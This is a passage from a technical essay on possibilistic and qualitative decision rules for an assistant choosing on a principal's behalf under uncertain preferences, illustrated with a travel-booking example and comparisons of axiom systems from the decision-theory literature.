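Dubois and Prade's original 1995 system had six axioms, but Zapico found that the proof relied on an assumption the theorem did not state. In Zapico's counterexample, three outcomes have satisfaction levels 0, u₁ and 1, and no grade of plausibility corresponds to u₁. No mixture of the best and worst outcomes then equals the middle one, so the formula's ranking violates the continuity axiom. The corrected theorem excludes this case by requiring the map from plausibility to satisfaction to reach every level, which means the agent's satisfaction scale can't have more levels than its plausibility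 scale. An assistant that recognizes only "plausible", "barely plausible" and "impossible" can still apply the formula with five satisfaction levels, but the theorem does not justify doing so.

The other problem was that two axioms were redundant. The axiom for reducing compound lotteries to simple ones follows from the definition of a mixture. Another axiom, which required a set of fully possible outcomes to be exactly as good as one of its members, follows from ranking, independence and continuity. This second axiom still describes the rule well, because the agent values the set the same as its worst member, whereas expected utility would give it an average value that may not match any member.

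The optimistic rule has a parallel theorem. Uncertainty attraction replaces uncertainty aversion, so M ≽ L whenever L(x) ≤ M(x) for every x. Continuity now matches every lottery with one of the form (λ/b, 1/w), in which the worst outcome is fully possible. The other two axioms are unchanged.

| Condition | Expected utility | Possibilistic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, transitive ranking | Required | Kept |
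| Equals can replace each other in a mixture | Holds | Kept, with the new kind of mixture |
| A mixture of two unequal lotteries lies strictly between them | Required | Dropped, since the mixture may equal either one |
| Continuity | If T lies between P and Q, some mixture of P and Q is worse than T and another is better | Replaced by an exact match with a mixture of b and w |
| Attitude to uncertainty | Left to the person's utilities | Added as an axiom |

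### An axiom system without a fixed attitude

Giang and Shenoy keep the ranking and independence axioms but change the other two. They call any lottery (λ/b, μ/w) a standard lottery, and their continuity axiom requires only that each single outcome be as good as some standard lottery, which need not make the best outcome fully possible. They replace uncertainty aversion with a monotonicity axiom. It ranks standard lotteries strictly along the line described earlier, from certainty of the best outcome, through the case where both outcomes are fully possible, down to certainty of the worst.

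They prove that a ranking satisfies these four axioms exactly when the two-part utility produces it. The proof again replaces every outcome with a standard lottery and collects the results, but now it must track the possibilities of both b and w. The axioms mention neither caution nor boldness, since the agent expresses its attitude through the pairs it chooses.

Giang and Shenoy also claim that the pessimistic and optimistic systems are special cases of theirs. This is true of the numerical formulas, which are special cases of the two-part utility, but the axioms conflict. The worst outcome is a standard lottery, (0/b, 1/w), and the monotonicity axiom ranks it strictly below every lottery in which b is fully possible. The pessimistic continuity axiom requires it to rank equal to one of those lotteries, so no ranking can satisfy both axioms.

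A weaker monotonicity axiom removes the conflict. It requires only that a standard lottery not get worse when b becomes more possible or w less possible. Pessimistic and optimistic rankings both satisfy this version. The systems therefore disagree about whether such a change must make the lottery strictly better, and in particular about whether some possibility of the best outcome must count in a lottery's favor.

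### Ranking options directly

With lotteries, the agent starts from a possibility distribution, and the theorem justifies how it then chooses. Leonard Savage's 1954 approach assumes less, since it starts from the agent's ranking of options, which Savage called acts, and derives both beliefs and utilities from that ranking. Dubois and colleagues adapted this method to possibility theory.

An option is a row of results, one for each hypothesis. Given two rows f and k and a claim E about the principal's preferences, fEk is the row with f's results under the hypotheses that make E true and k's results under the others. A single result x also stands for the constant row that has x under every hypothesis. The agent must rank every possible row, including many that don't correspond to anything it could do.

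The table compares Savage's conditions with what remains of them under the possibilistic rules. A claim is null if its results never affect the ranking. F is a second claim.

| Condition | Savage | Possibilistic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | ≽ is complete and transitive | Kept |
| Sure-thing principle | If fEk ≽ gEk, then fEk′ ≽ gEk′ | Weakened: if fEk ≻ gEk, then fEk′ ≽ gEk′ |
| Better results under a claim | If E is not null, xEk ≽ yEk exactly when x ≽ y | Weakened: if x ≽ y, then xEk ≽ yEk |
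| Bets on claims | If x ≻ x′ and y ≻ y′, then xEx′ ≽ xFx′ exactly when yEy′ ≽ yFy′ | Weakened: if xEx′ ≻ xFx′, then yEy′ ≽ yFy′ |
| Non-triviality | Some x and x′ satisfy x ≻ x′ | Kept |
| Fine division | If f ≻ g, some division of the hypotheses is so fine that putting any result x into either row on one part leaves f ≻ g | Dropped, since the list of hypotheses is finite |

The sure-thing principle lets an agent ignore whatever two options have in common. The condition on better results means that a better result under any claim that matters makes the option better. The condition on bets means that the choice between betting on E and betting on F should not depend on the stakes. Each weakened version allows a strict preference to become a tie but not to reverse.

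The weakened conditions don't determine a single formula, so Dubois and colleagues add conditions on combined rows. Let f ∧ g be the row with the worse of f's and g's results under each hypothesis, and f ∨ g the row with the better one.

Conjunctive dominance: if g ≻ f and k ≻ f, then g ∧ k ≻ f

Disjunctive dominance: if f ≻ g and f ≻ k, then f ≻ g ∨ k

Each has a restricted form in which k must be a constant row. Restricted conjunctive dominance means that if g and a guaranteed result y both beat f, then g still beats f after every result of g better than y is replaced with y. Restricted disjunctive dominance means that if f beats both g and a guaranteed result y, then f still beats g after every result of g worse than y is replaced with y.

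All three theorems use ranking, non-triviality and the weakened condition on better results. Together with both restricted dominance conditions, these axioms characterize the Sugeno integrals. Replacing restricted conjunctive dominance with its full form characterizes the pessimistic rule, and replacing restricted disjunctive dominance with its full form characterizes the optimistic rule. The weakened sure-thing principle follows from the last two theorems, so it doesn't have to be assumed.

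The proof first uses the agent's ranking of constant rows, which give the same result in every state, to determine how good each result is. It then determines how confident the agent is in an event E from the ranking of bets that bring the best result b if E is true and the worst result w otherwise. Because the agent ranks bets and constant rows together, confidence and satisfaction share one scale. The survey *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty* (2003) classifies decision rules by whether they make this commensurability assumption.

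A bet on E with a smaller prize x is the bet with prize b capped at x, so restricted conjunctive dominance makes its value the smaller of x and the confidence in E. Every row is the ∨-combination of such bets, one for each level it reaches. Restricted disjunctive dominance makes the row's value the largest of these bets' values, which is the Sugeno integral. Full conjunctive dominance also makes the confidence in "E and F" equal to the smaller of the confidences in E and in F. Confidence is then a necessity measure, and the integral becomes the pessimistic rule.

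### Giving up averages

Expected utility satisfies neither dominance condition. Dubois and colleagues give an example in which g is worth 1,000 with probability 0.93 and 2 otherwise, while f is worth 3 in the first case and 100 in the second. The averages are 930.14 for g and 9.79 for f, so both g and a guaranteed 10 rank above f. Capping g at 10 lowers its average to 9.44, which puts it below f.

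Their informal example is a lottery whose prize is a trip to the seaside. The organizers replace the prize with a trip to the mountains, which the player likes less. A player who ranks options by a Sugeno integral values the new ticket exactly as much as either the old ticket, because winning seemed too implausible for the prize to matter, or a certain trip to the mountains. An expected-utility player who gives winning a probability between 0 and 1 values the new ticket less than the old ticket and less than a certain trip to the mountains.

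Whether someone acting for another should accept conjunctive dominance depends on how much a good result under a false hypothesis is worth. Suppose Nora wants either a quiet hotel or a lively one, and both hypotheses are fully plausible. The quiet hotel has level 1 if she wants quiet and 0.3 if she wants lively, the lively hotel has the reverse, and a third hotel has 0.5 under both hypotheses. If the levels are utilities and the hypotheses are equally probable, the quiet and lively hotels each average 0.65 and beat the third. This ranking violates conjunctive dominance, because the ∧-combination of the quiet and lively hotels has level 0.3 under both hypotheses, which is worse than the third hotel's 0.5.

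One argument for the axiom is that Nora will never experience a level of 0.65, because only one hypothesis is true and a level of 1 under the false one does nothing for her. Zapico makes a similar point about decisions that are taken once or whose results do not compensate for each other, and regards expected utility as suited to repeated decisions whose results add up. An assistant who books one honeymoon cannot make up for a bad result with good ones elsewhere, as a company that books thousands of business trips can.

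The argument does not settle even the single booking. Nora might say that a chance of a perfect stay is worth some risk of a poor one. Whether it is depends on how far 1 is above 0.5 and how far 0.3 is below it. Conjunctive dominance is a defensible way to choose when the agent knows only the order of these values and cannot compare the distances, but the axiom requires the agent to ignore the distances even when it knows them.

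An equivalent condition, which Zapico states, shows the pessimistic attitude more directly:

if fEg ≻ f, then f ≽ gEf

If replacing f's results outside E with those of g improves f, then f's weak point lies outside E, and replacing its results inside E instead cannot improve f. Option A, with levels 1, 0.2 and 0, has its weak point at h2. Raising the level under h2 from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the score from 0.4 to 0.6, but no change under h1 or h3 can raise it. An agent acting for someone else can at least explain such a ranking, because it can always name the hypothesis that limits an option's score.

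### How the sure-thing principle fails

Options C and D from the earlier example differ only under h2.

| Option | h1 (plausibility 1) | h2 (0.6) | h3 (0.2) | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C with 1 under h1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D with 1 under h1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

C and D tie when both have level 0.4 under h1. If both have level 1 there instead, their scores become 0.4 and 0.8, so D ranks higher. By the sure-thing principle, this change should not affect their ranking, because it is the same for both options.

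To see why it does, split the score into two parts. Let E be the set of hypotheses under which the options may differ. Let P(f) be the smallest adjusted value of f inside E, and let c be the smallest adjusted value of the shared results outside E. Then

Pes(fEk) = min(P(f), c)

Here E contains only h2, with P(C) = 0.4 and P(D) = 0.8. The difference is hidden in the original pair because c is 0.4, and it appears when the change raises c to 0.8. Under expected utility, the shared results add the same amount to both totals, so they always cancel.

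The same formula shows that changing the shared results can turn a strict preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. If fEk ≻ gEk, then min(P(f), c) > min(P(g), c), which requires P(f) > P(g). If any other shared results k′ replace k, giving a new value c′, then min(P(f), c′) is still at least as large as min(P(g), c′). The two are equal when c′ is no larger than P(g), and otherwise f remains strictly preferred. For the optimistic rule, the same argument works with maximum in place of minimum.

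Other Sugeno integrals lack this protection, as Dubois and colleagues show. The definition of a Sugeno integral allows a confidence function over four hypotheses, h1 to h4, that assigns 0.2 to {h1, h3}, 0.6 to {h2, h3}, 0.6 to {h1, h4} and 0.2 to {h2, h4}. Suppose one option has level 1 under h1 and 0 under h2, and a second has 0 under h1 and 1 under h2. If both options have 1 under h3 and 0 under h4, the second wins by 0.6 to 0.2. If both have 0 under h3 and 1 under h4, the first wins by the same margin.

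The no-reversal property also limits what the possibilistic rules can describe. In an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that a yellow ball also wins, so this is a strict reversal. Neither the pessimistic nor the optimistic rule can produce it, although caution is the usual explanation for it.

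An agent acting for Nora has good reason to want the full principle, because no hypothesis about her favours C over D and one fairly plausible hypothesis favours D. If the agent is indifferent and books C, it cannot defend the choice by saying that both options were mediocre under h1. Without the full principle, the agent also loses a simple way to reason in steps, because its preference "given that h2 is true" may depend on results under hypotheses it has set aside. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of conditional choices is therefore unfinished.

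The full principle also has a drawback. Together with Savage's other conditions on rankings, results and bets, it makes the agent's confidence in claims additive: if A overlaps with neither B nor C, then B is at least as likely as C exactly when "A or B" is at least as likely as "A or C". An agent that considers price, climate and time equally likely must then consider "climate or time" more likely than price, provided none of the three is null. If it had listed climate and time as one hypothesis and considered that hypothesis and price equally likely, "climate or time" would have been only as likely as price. When an assistant draws up the list itself, it may be undesirable for its choices to depend on how it grouped the hypotheses.

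Under the weakened principle, irrelevant results shared by two options can make the agent indifferent between them but cannot reverse its choice, which would be the worse error for the principal. The indifference between C and D is still a defect, but a suitable tie-breaker can remove it without restoring additivity.

### Should an agent be averse to uncertainty on someone else's behalf?

Uncertainty aversion is the most disputed of the axioms. Its condition that L(x) ≤ M(x) for every x means that L carries more information than M, and Giang and Shenoy see no good reason to treat this comparison of information as a comparison of value. They concede that information has value, but argue that it is rarely a criterion of choice and that people who decide under uncertainty mostly follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory rather than Shannon's information theory.

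The pessimistic rule is less extreme than this suggests. Making an outcome more possible lowers an option's score only if the outcome is worse than that score; otherwise the score stays the same. An option certain to yield 0.4 keeps its score of 0.4 if 0.8 also becomes possible, but its score can fall if 0.1 does. So the agent does not value information for its own sake, and objects to a new possibility only if it could disappoint the principal.

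There is good reason for that attitude when someone chooses for another person. If the assistant guesses wrong, Nora sits on the coach for nine hours. She has not agreed to the gamble, and the assistant may not know how much risk she would accept, whereas a person gambling with their own money at least knows how much they would accept.

Incentives are another reason to prefer the pessimistic rule. Under uncertainty attraction, an assistant that has asked Nora nothing can score every option at its best level and justify almost any booking. Under the pessimistic rule, the same assistant has to score every option at its worst level, and an answer that rules out some hypotheses can't lower any score. This guarantee can fail when the assistant considers some hypotheses more plausible than others. Option B scores 0.6, but if an answer ruled out h1 and h2, h3 would become fully plausible and B would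 score 0.4. An assistant that favors B could therefore still have an incentive not to ask. An employer or regulator writing rules for agents would care about these incentives even if each gamble seemed reasonable.

The most damaging objection to uncertainty aversion again involves options C and D. As lotteries, both give level 0.4 possibility 1, and D also gives level 0.8 possibility 0.6. Every outcome is at least as possible under D as under C, so uncertainty aversion requires C ≽ D. But D is at least as good as C under every hypothesis about Nora's wishes and better under h2, so any sensible agent should also accept D ≽ C. The agent can satisfy both requirements only by ranking the options equally, so the axiom forbids it to strictly prefer D.

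The axioms also produce, in two separate ways, the tie noted earlier between certainty of the worst outcome, w, and a lottery in which w and the best outcome, b, are both fully possible. An agent that wants to prefer the lottery for its chance of b has to give up both continuity and uncertainty aversion. Giang and Shenoy note that relaxing continuity alone would not help, because uncertainty aversion still leads to the tie. If only uncertainty aversion is dropped, the tie follows from continuity and independence. By continuity, w is as good as some lottery (1/b, λ/w). The agent can write w as a mixture of w with itself and, by independence, replace one copy with that lottery. The result is (1/b, 1/w), which is therefore as good as w.

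The axiom may also express the agent's attitude to risk rather than the principal's. If Nora has often said that she would rather risk a dull evening than miss a great one, her appetite for risk is one of her preferences, and an assistant that overrides it with its own caution is not acting for her. The four pessimistic axioms cannot represent this appetite, but Giang and Shenoy's system can, through the standard lotteries that the agent matches with each outcome. Caution can also work against principals whose tastes the agent understands poorly. The less the agent can rule out about their tastes, the more often it will choose something tolerable to everybody, even when they would have loved something unusual.

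These arguments support part of the axiom. If the best outcome is fully possible, making the worst outcome more possible should never improve a lottery. Giang and Shenoy's monotonicity axiom agrees with uncertainty aversion on this point, and an agent acting for someone else has good reason to accept it. The rest of the axiom, which gives no value to making the best outcome more possible, is harder to defend. It can serve an agent that only needs to know which options are safe enough, but an agent that treats the resulting ties as genuine indifference will sometimes pass over an option its principal would have preferred.

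The ranking axiom is less controversial, but it is hard to satisfy with rough information. It requires the assistant to compare every pair of lotteries or rows, including imaginary ones, and the assistant may be unable to say whether a small risk of offending Nora is worse than a large risk of boring her. Zapico extends the lottery system to scales on which some grades of plausibility or levels of satisfaction are not comparable. The resulting ranking is partial and may leave the assistant with several options. It still has to book one of them, but it doesn't have to claim that the choice follows from what it knows about Nora.

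## Comparing satisfaction across preference hypotheses

The pessimistic rule takes the smallest of several numbers, each from a different preference hypothesis. To apply it, Nora's assistant has to compare satisfaction across hypotheses, judging whether a slow coach would annoy a Nora in a hurry more than the train fare would annoy a Nora who watches her spending. The rule also takes the larger of a satisfaction level and a degree of implausibility, which requires commensurability between the two. Maximin doesn't use plausibility, so it needs only comparison across hypotheses.

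Results are easy to compare across hypotheses when the uncertainty is about the world. An hour's delay is the same whether roadworks or an accident caused it, and Savage's condition on better results requires consequences to keep their ranking in every state. Tickets to Brussels violate that condition, because a nine-hour coach ride is a good result if price matters most to Nora and a bad one if time does. The assistant can satisfy the condition by treating satisfaction levels as the consequences, since level 0.6 is better than level 0.5 whatever Nora wants. The earlier theorems then apply exactly, but the assistant has assumed that "level 0.6" means the same thing under every hypothesis.

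### Two ways to change the winner

The example with options A to D shows how much depends on each assumption. Suppose the agent lowers the levels under h1 from 1 to 0.4 for A, from 0.6 to 0.2 for B, and from 0.4 to 0 for C and D. This keeps the order under h1 and changes only how satisfaction under h1 compares with satisfaction under the other hypotheses. The agent now thinks that even the best option would leave the principal fairly dissatisfied if h1 were true.

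Alternatively, suppose the agent restores those levels and lowers the plausibility of h2 from 0.6 to 0.2 and of h3 from 0.2 to 0. The order of the hypotheses is again unchanged, but the floors for h2 and h3 rise to 0.8 and 1.

| Option | Original pessimistic score | New levels under h1 | New plausibility of h2 and h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
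| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Either change makes the pessimistic rule rank A above B instead of B above A. So an agent can't tell which option the rule ranks higher if it knows only how the options rank under each hypothesis and how the hypotheses rank by plausibility.

Fargier and Perny use an example to isolate commensurability between plausibility and satisfaction, keeping satisfaction levels comparable across states. One state has plausibility 1 and the other 0.5. Act f gives the best of four results in the more plausible state and the worst in the other, while act g gives the second-best and third-best, respectively. If the four results have levels 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, all lie below the floor of 0.5, so the less plausible state has no influence and f ranks higher, by 0.4 to 0.3. If the levels are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, all lie above the floor, so f's bad result counts and g ranks higher,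 by 0.7 to 0.6. Fargier and Perny conclude that an analyst must question the decision maker to obtain the joint order of plausibility and satisfaction.

Recoding Nora's whole table while preserving the order of its levels cannot change maximin's choice of the train, but recoding a single column can. Suppose Nora would find the coach only a little slow if she were in a hurry. The levels under the time hypothesis might then be 0.7 for the coach, 0.8 for the train and 1 for the plane. The worst cases would be 0.7 for the coach and 0.6 for the train, so maximin would select the coach.

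### Choosing by the cases in favour

An agent that rejects both assumptions still knows how the options rank under each hypothesis and how likely the hypotheses are. Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, study what they consider the most natural rule for such an agent, known as the lifting rule:

f ≽ g exactly when "f is at least as good as g" is at least as likely as "g is at least as good as f"

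The agent compares two options at a time and never compares a result under one hypothesis with a result under another. If it measures likelihood by probability, however, its preferences can form a cycle, in which each option is worse than another. Dubois and colleagues show this with three acts and six states. The example below uses their published values, with the acts as options X, Y and Z and the states as preference hypotheses.

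| Hypothesis | Probability | X | Y | Z | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2/9 | 5 | 0 | −25 | X, Y, Z |
| h2 | 1/9 | 100 | −15 | 0 | X, Z, Y |
| h3 | 1/9 | 0 | 100 | −40 | Y, X, Z |
| h4 | 2/9 | 0 | −10 | 20 | Z, X, Y |
| h5 | 1/9 | −10 | 0 | 40 | Z, Y, X |
| h6 | 2/9 | −10 | 10 | 0 | Y, Z, X |

X is better than Y under h1, h2 and h4, Y is better than Z under h1, h3 and h6, and Z is better than X under h4, h5 and h6. Each of these three sets of hypotheses has a total probability of 5/9, so the agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Whichever option it books, its rule makes it prefer another, and if each change of booking costs a fee, it can keep switching and paying indefinitely.

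This result depends only on the orders in the last column. If the values were utilities that the agent could compare across hypotheses, the averages would be 80/9 for X, 85/9 for Y and −10/9 for Z, and Y would win. A rule that compares options in pairs can produce a cycle, unlike one that gives each option a single score. Such cycles also occur in majority voting, where they are called the Condorcet paradox.

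Fargier and Perny show that three equally probable hypotheses are enough to produce a cycle. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their cycle disappears because the most probable hypothesis outweighs the other two combined. Nora's assistant used these probabilities earlier, so the lifting rule follows the price hypothesis and ranks the coach first, the train second and the plane third.

### What it takes to avoid cycles

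Dubois and colleagues prove that if strict preference is transitive, a hypothesis that is more likely than each of two others must also be more likely than the two combined. The simplest form of their argument uses three options. Suppose h1 ranks X above Y and Y above Z, h2 ranks Y and Z equally and both above X, and h3 ranks X and Y equally and both below Z. X and Y differ only under h1 and h2, so the agent prefers X to Y if h1 is more likely than h2. Y and Z differ only under h1 and h3, so it prefers Y to Z if h1 is more likely than h3. By transitivity it must then prefer X to Z, although h2 and h3 both favour Z. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 violate this requirement because h2 and h3 have a combined probability of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for h1.

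Possibility theory meets the requirement because it takes the maximum of plausibilities and does not add them. When the agent measures likelihood by necessity, the lifting rule becomes

f ≽ g exactly when Π(f is better than g) ≥ Π(g is better than f)

The agent looks for the most plausible hypotheses under which the two options differ. If the same option is better under all of these, the agent prefers it. If each option is better under some of them, the options tie.

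Strict preference can no longer form a cycle, because if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. To prove this, let p be the highest plausibility of any hypothesis under which X differs from Y or Y differs from Z. No hypothesis with plausibility p or higher puts Y above X or Z above Y, and at least one with plausibility exactly p puts X above Y or Y above Z. That hypothesis puts X above Z, and no hypothesis at least as plausible puts Z above X, so X beats Z.

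Ties are not transitive. Suppose price, climate and time are each fully plausible as Nora's deciding criterion. Ticket A would satisfy her if the criterion is price or climate, ticket B only if it is time, and ticket C only if it is price. A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A strictly beats C. A tie here means that the most plausible hypotheses favor different options, so it isn't evidence that the options are equally good. An agent that repeatedly exchanges one tied option for another can therefore end up with one strictly worse than it started with. It should choose an option that no other option strictly beats. A finite list always contains at least one, because there are no strict cycles.

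### Indecisive or reckless

This version of the rule ranks A first, then B, D and C. Unlike the pessimistic rule, it separates D from C, because hypotheses under which two options are equally satisfactory do not affect their ranking. But it puts A first because of h1 alone, however much the principal would dislike A under h2. Under total ignorance, the rule prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under at least one. It therefore settles few comparisons, and all three of Nora's tickets remain.

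Dubois and colleagues illustrate both faults with Savage's example of a cook who has five eggs in an omelette and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it straight into the omelette, break it into a separate cup first, or throw it away. Under the rule, the cook breaks the egg into the omelette if it is more plausibly fresh and throws it away if it is more plausibly rotten. If the cook has no opinion, all three acts tie. The cup is never strictly best, although most people with serious doubts about an egg would use it. The pessimistic rule chooses the cup in a state of relative ignorance, but it requires commensurability.

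Fargier and Perny show that this trade-off also arises outside possibility theory. They require that the ranking of two acts depend only on which one has the better result in each state, a condition they call qualitative independence. They also assume that strict preference is transitive, that at least three results differ in value, and that Savage's condition on better results holds. Together, these conditions imply that exactly one group of states forms an oligarchy. If one act is better in every state of the group, it is strictly preferred, whatever the results in the other states. If each act is better in some state of the group, neither is strictly preferred. One act is seldom better in every state of a large group, and a group with only one state is what voting theorists call a dictator.

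If indifference must also be transitive, the hypotheses that matter must be strictly ordered by plausibility, with each one decisive whenever the acts are equally good under all the more plausible ones. The agent could then never treat two of them as equally plausible, so it could not represent ignorance.

These theorems assume that results have the same ranking in every state, but preference hypotheses exist because the ranking varies. Fargier and Perny consider letting the ranking depend on the state, and find that the agent still has to combine several rankings into one, with similar difficulties. Requiring only the absence of cycles does not help much either, because some state then has an absolute veto. A probabilistic agent with only three tickets to choose from may find that they form no cycle, but it cannot be sure of this before it checks.

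### Keeping part of the scale

The agent can compare satisfaction across hypotheses with less than a full common scale. Fargier and Perny suggest fixing a reference result for each state, which represents what the decision maker aspires to, and ranking acts by how likely they are to be at least as good as the reference. When a principal's preferences are uncertain, the agent would judge under each hypothesis whether an option is good enough. Each option then has a single degree of likelihood of being good enough, so the ranking is transitive.

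Suppose the agent counts A and B as good enough under h1, B and D under h2, and nothing under h3. The necessity that B is good enough is then 0.8, compared with 0.4 for A and 0 for C and D. Both changes that made A win under the pessimistic rule leave B first here. Relabelling the levels under h1 has no effect as long as A and B remain good enough. Lowering the possibility of h2 to 0.2 and of h3 to 0 raises B's necessity to 1 and A's to 0.8.

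The drawback of this robustness is that the agent no longer distinguishes a tolerable result from a perfect one. The choice of reference can also determine which option the agent chooses. If the reference makes only A good enough under h1, A keeps its necessity of 0.4 while B falls to 0. The reference should not be one of the available options. If the assistant measured every ticket against the train, the train would be good enough under every hypothesis, and no other ticket could rank above it.

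Another proposal by Fargier and Perny still compares satisfaction across hypotheses and drops only the assumption of commensurability. One act ranks at least as high as another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of satisfaction. The table applies this rule to the original example, measuring likelihood by necessity.

| Level to reach | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
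| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B does at least as well as C and D in every row and better in the third, so the agent can reject C and D without comparing plausibility with satisfaction. It can't rank A and B this way, because B is more certain to reach the lower satisfaction levels and A is more certain to reach the higher ones. In this example, commensurability matters only for the choice between A and B.

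### Ways to calibrate the levels

An agent that needs a full ranking has to obtain the missing comparisons. A simple method is to give the best option under each hypothesis level 1 and the worst level 0. For options A to D, this does not settle the choice. A would score 0.4 and C and D would score 0, while B would win only if its levels under both h1 and h2 were above 0.4, and the method sets neither level. The method also gives every hypothesis the full range from 0 to 1, however weak the preference. If Nora cares only mildly about the climate, the plane still gets level 0 under the climate hypothesis, as though she would hate it. Adding a private jet as an option could then raise the plane's level, even though the flight is unchanged.

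Reference outcomes from outside the menu work better. Missing the meeting in Brussels would probably be about as bad for Nora whether she cares most about price, climate or time. The assistant can then identify the tickets that, under each hypothesis, are barely better than missing the meeting. Two such reference outcomes divide the options into three bands that the assistant can compare across hypotheses. It still assumes that missing the meeting is equally bad under all three hypotheses, but this assumption concerns only one outcome, and the assistant may have evidence for it.

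Verbal scales are the easiest to use. The assistant might sort results by whether Nora would "hate it", "put up with it", "be content" or "be delighted". Every hypothesis is about the same person, so the assistant doesn't need to ask whether two people mean the same thing by "content". The words help less if the hypotheses disagree about how easily Nora is pleased, because "put up with" could then describe very different experiences. A scale with few words also produces many ties. The scale doesn't establish commensurability either, so the assistant must judge separately how "barely plausible" compares with "put up with".

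Nora can supply that judgment more easily than the assistant can. Once satisfaction can be compared across hypotheses and the plausibility order is fixed, A beats B only if the floor for h2 is above B's level of 0.6. The assistant can settle this with one question, asking whether she would prefer something she is sure to find fairly good or something she would most likely love but might dislike, given how plausible the disappointing case is. She can answer without using numbers, and the assistant can reuse her answer when it cannot reach her. Before asking, the assistant should work out which comparison could change the decision, since most of the scale will make no difference.

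Questions that compare satisfaction across hypotheses are harder to answer. If Nora knows that price matters most to her, she has never had to choose between her own satisfaction and that of a Nora with other priorities, so her choices give no evidence of how the two compare. It would also be odd to ask her to compare them when the assistant could ask which hypothesis is true. The question makes more sense if she is unsure herself. For example, before she knows how long her meeting will last, she may have to choose between a cheap ticket that she would regret if she were in a hurry and an expensive one that she would regret if she were not. Her choice shows how she weighs the two regrets against each other, though it also reflects how likely she thinks each case is.

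### What expected utility has to assume

Expected utility requires comparisons across hypotheses too, but of differences in utility rather than levels. Adding the same amount to every option's utility under one hypothesis raises every option's expected utility equally, so the ranking stays the same. The assistant therefore does not need to know whether Nora is happier overall if she is in a hurry or if she is thrifty. But it must know how much the choice between coach and train matters to her in each case, because doubling every difference in utility under one hypothesis has the same effect on the ranking as doubling that hypothesis's weight.

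Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory gives no way to compare satisfaction across preference hypotheses, because it leaves the zero point and unit of a person's utilities arbitrary. Each hypothesis therefore has its own unit, and we cannot learn how to convert between these units from the choices of a person with one set of preferences. Fargier and Perny add that expected utility assumes commensurability between preference and uncertainty as well as cardinal utilities.

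Computer scientists and philosophers have both faced this problem. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) considers agents that decide for a user by assigning probabilities to the user's possible utility functions and averaging an option's expected utility across them. Boutilier warns that such decisions are sensitive, and the arbitrary units are one reason to expect this. Riedener (2015) defends a similar average for people who are uncertain which axiology, or theory of what is good, is true, and explores its axiomatic foundations with results from state-dependent utility theory. In that theory, an outcome's value may vary with the state. An agent uncertain about preferences also needs this kind of theory, since the value of a coach ride depends on which hypothesis is true.

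### People who decline to use one scale

Some critics doubt that the scale exists, so better calibration would not satisfy them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize the common practice of representing a person's values by a single utility or reward function. They argue that some values are incommensurable, and give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may have a preferential gap, where neither option is better but the two are not equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite empirical work by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that some people's preferences are incomplete.

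A small improvement to one option breaks a tie but may not resolve a gap. If staying and leaving were exactly equally good, a slightly higher income at home would make staying better. With a gap, the person may still be unable to choose. A scale from 0 to 1 cannot represent this, because for any two levels on it, either they are equal or one is higher. The objection is that a complete ranking is not always the right description of what one person wants, so it applies even before the agent compares hypotheses.

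One reply is that rational people must fill the gaps in their preferences, or others could exploit them. Suppose the person trades the chance to move for staying, since neither is better, and then trades staying for a slightly worse version of the move. She ends up with something worse than she started with. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses an argument of this kind to defend complete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with work by Thornley and Petersen, who show that the person can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. That answer is convincing, at least for someone who remembers her earlier choices, so an agent can't conclude that its principal must have a complete ranking just because she is rational.

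A better reply is that the objection does not apply everywhere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other in narrow contexts, and give travel planning, where time competes with comfort, as one example. Nora's journey is such a case, so an assistant that arranges her trips can reasonably put the coach and the train on one scale. That does not justify doing the same for her choice of country or career.

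Possibility theory can also partly represent a gap in a person's preferences. The agent can list every complete ranking that agrees with the preferences the person does have, and treat each as a fully plausible hypothesis. The lifting rule then strictly prefers one option to another only if the person already does, and leaves the rest undecided. The pessimistic rule would go further and pick a compromise, but only by comparing satisfaction levels across rankings, which the person never did. The representation also misleadingly suggests that more information would reveal which ranking is the person's, when she does not have a complete ranking.

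Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value, then weighs the values against each other where the context allows it, and finally decides using a ranking that may be incomplete. An agent that follows this model would assign satisfaction levels only where it has reason to think that its principal would weigh the values against each other. If she would not weigh them, the agent can still discard any option that she clearly likes less than another and let her choose from the rest. If it has to act before she can answer, it will have to pick one of the remaining options and should tell her that it made the choice itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system built to rank everything could steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they have formed a preference.

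## Ties, ignored improvements and lexicographic repairs

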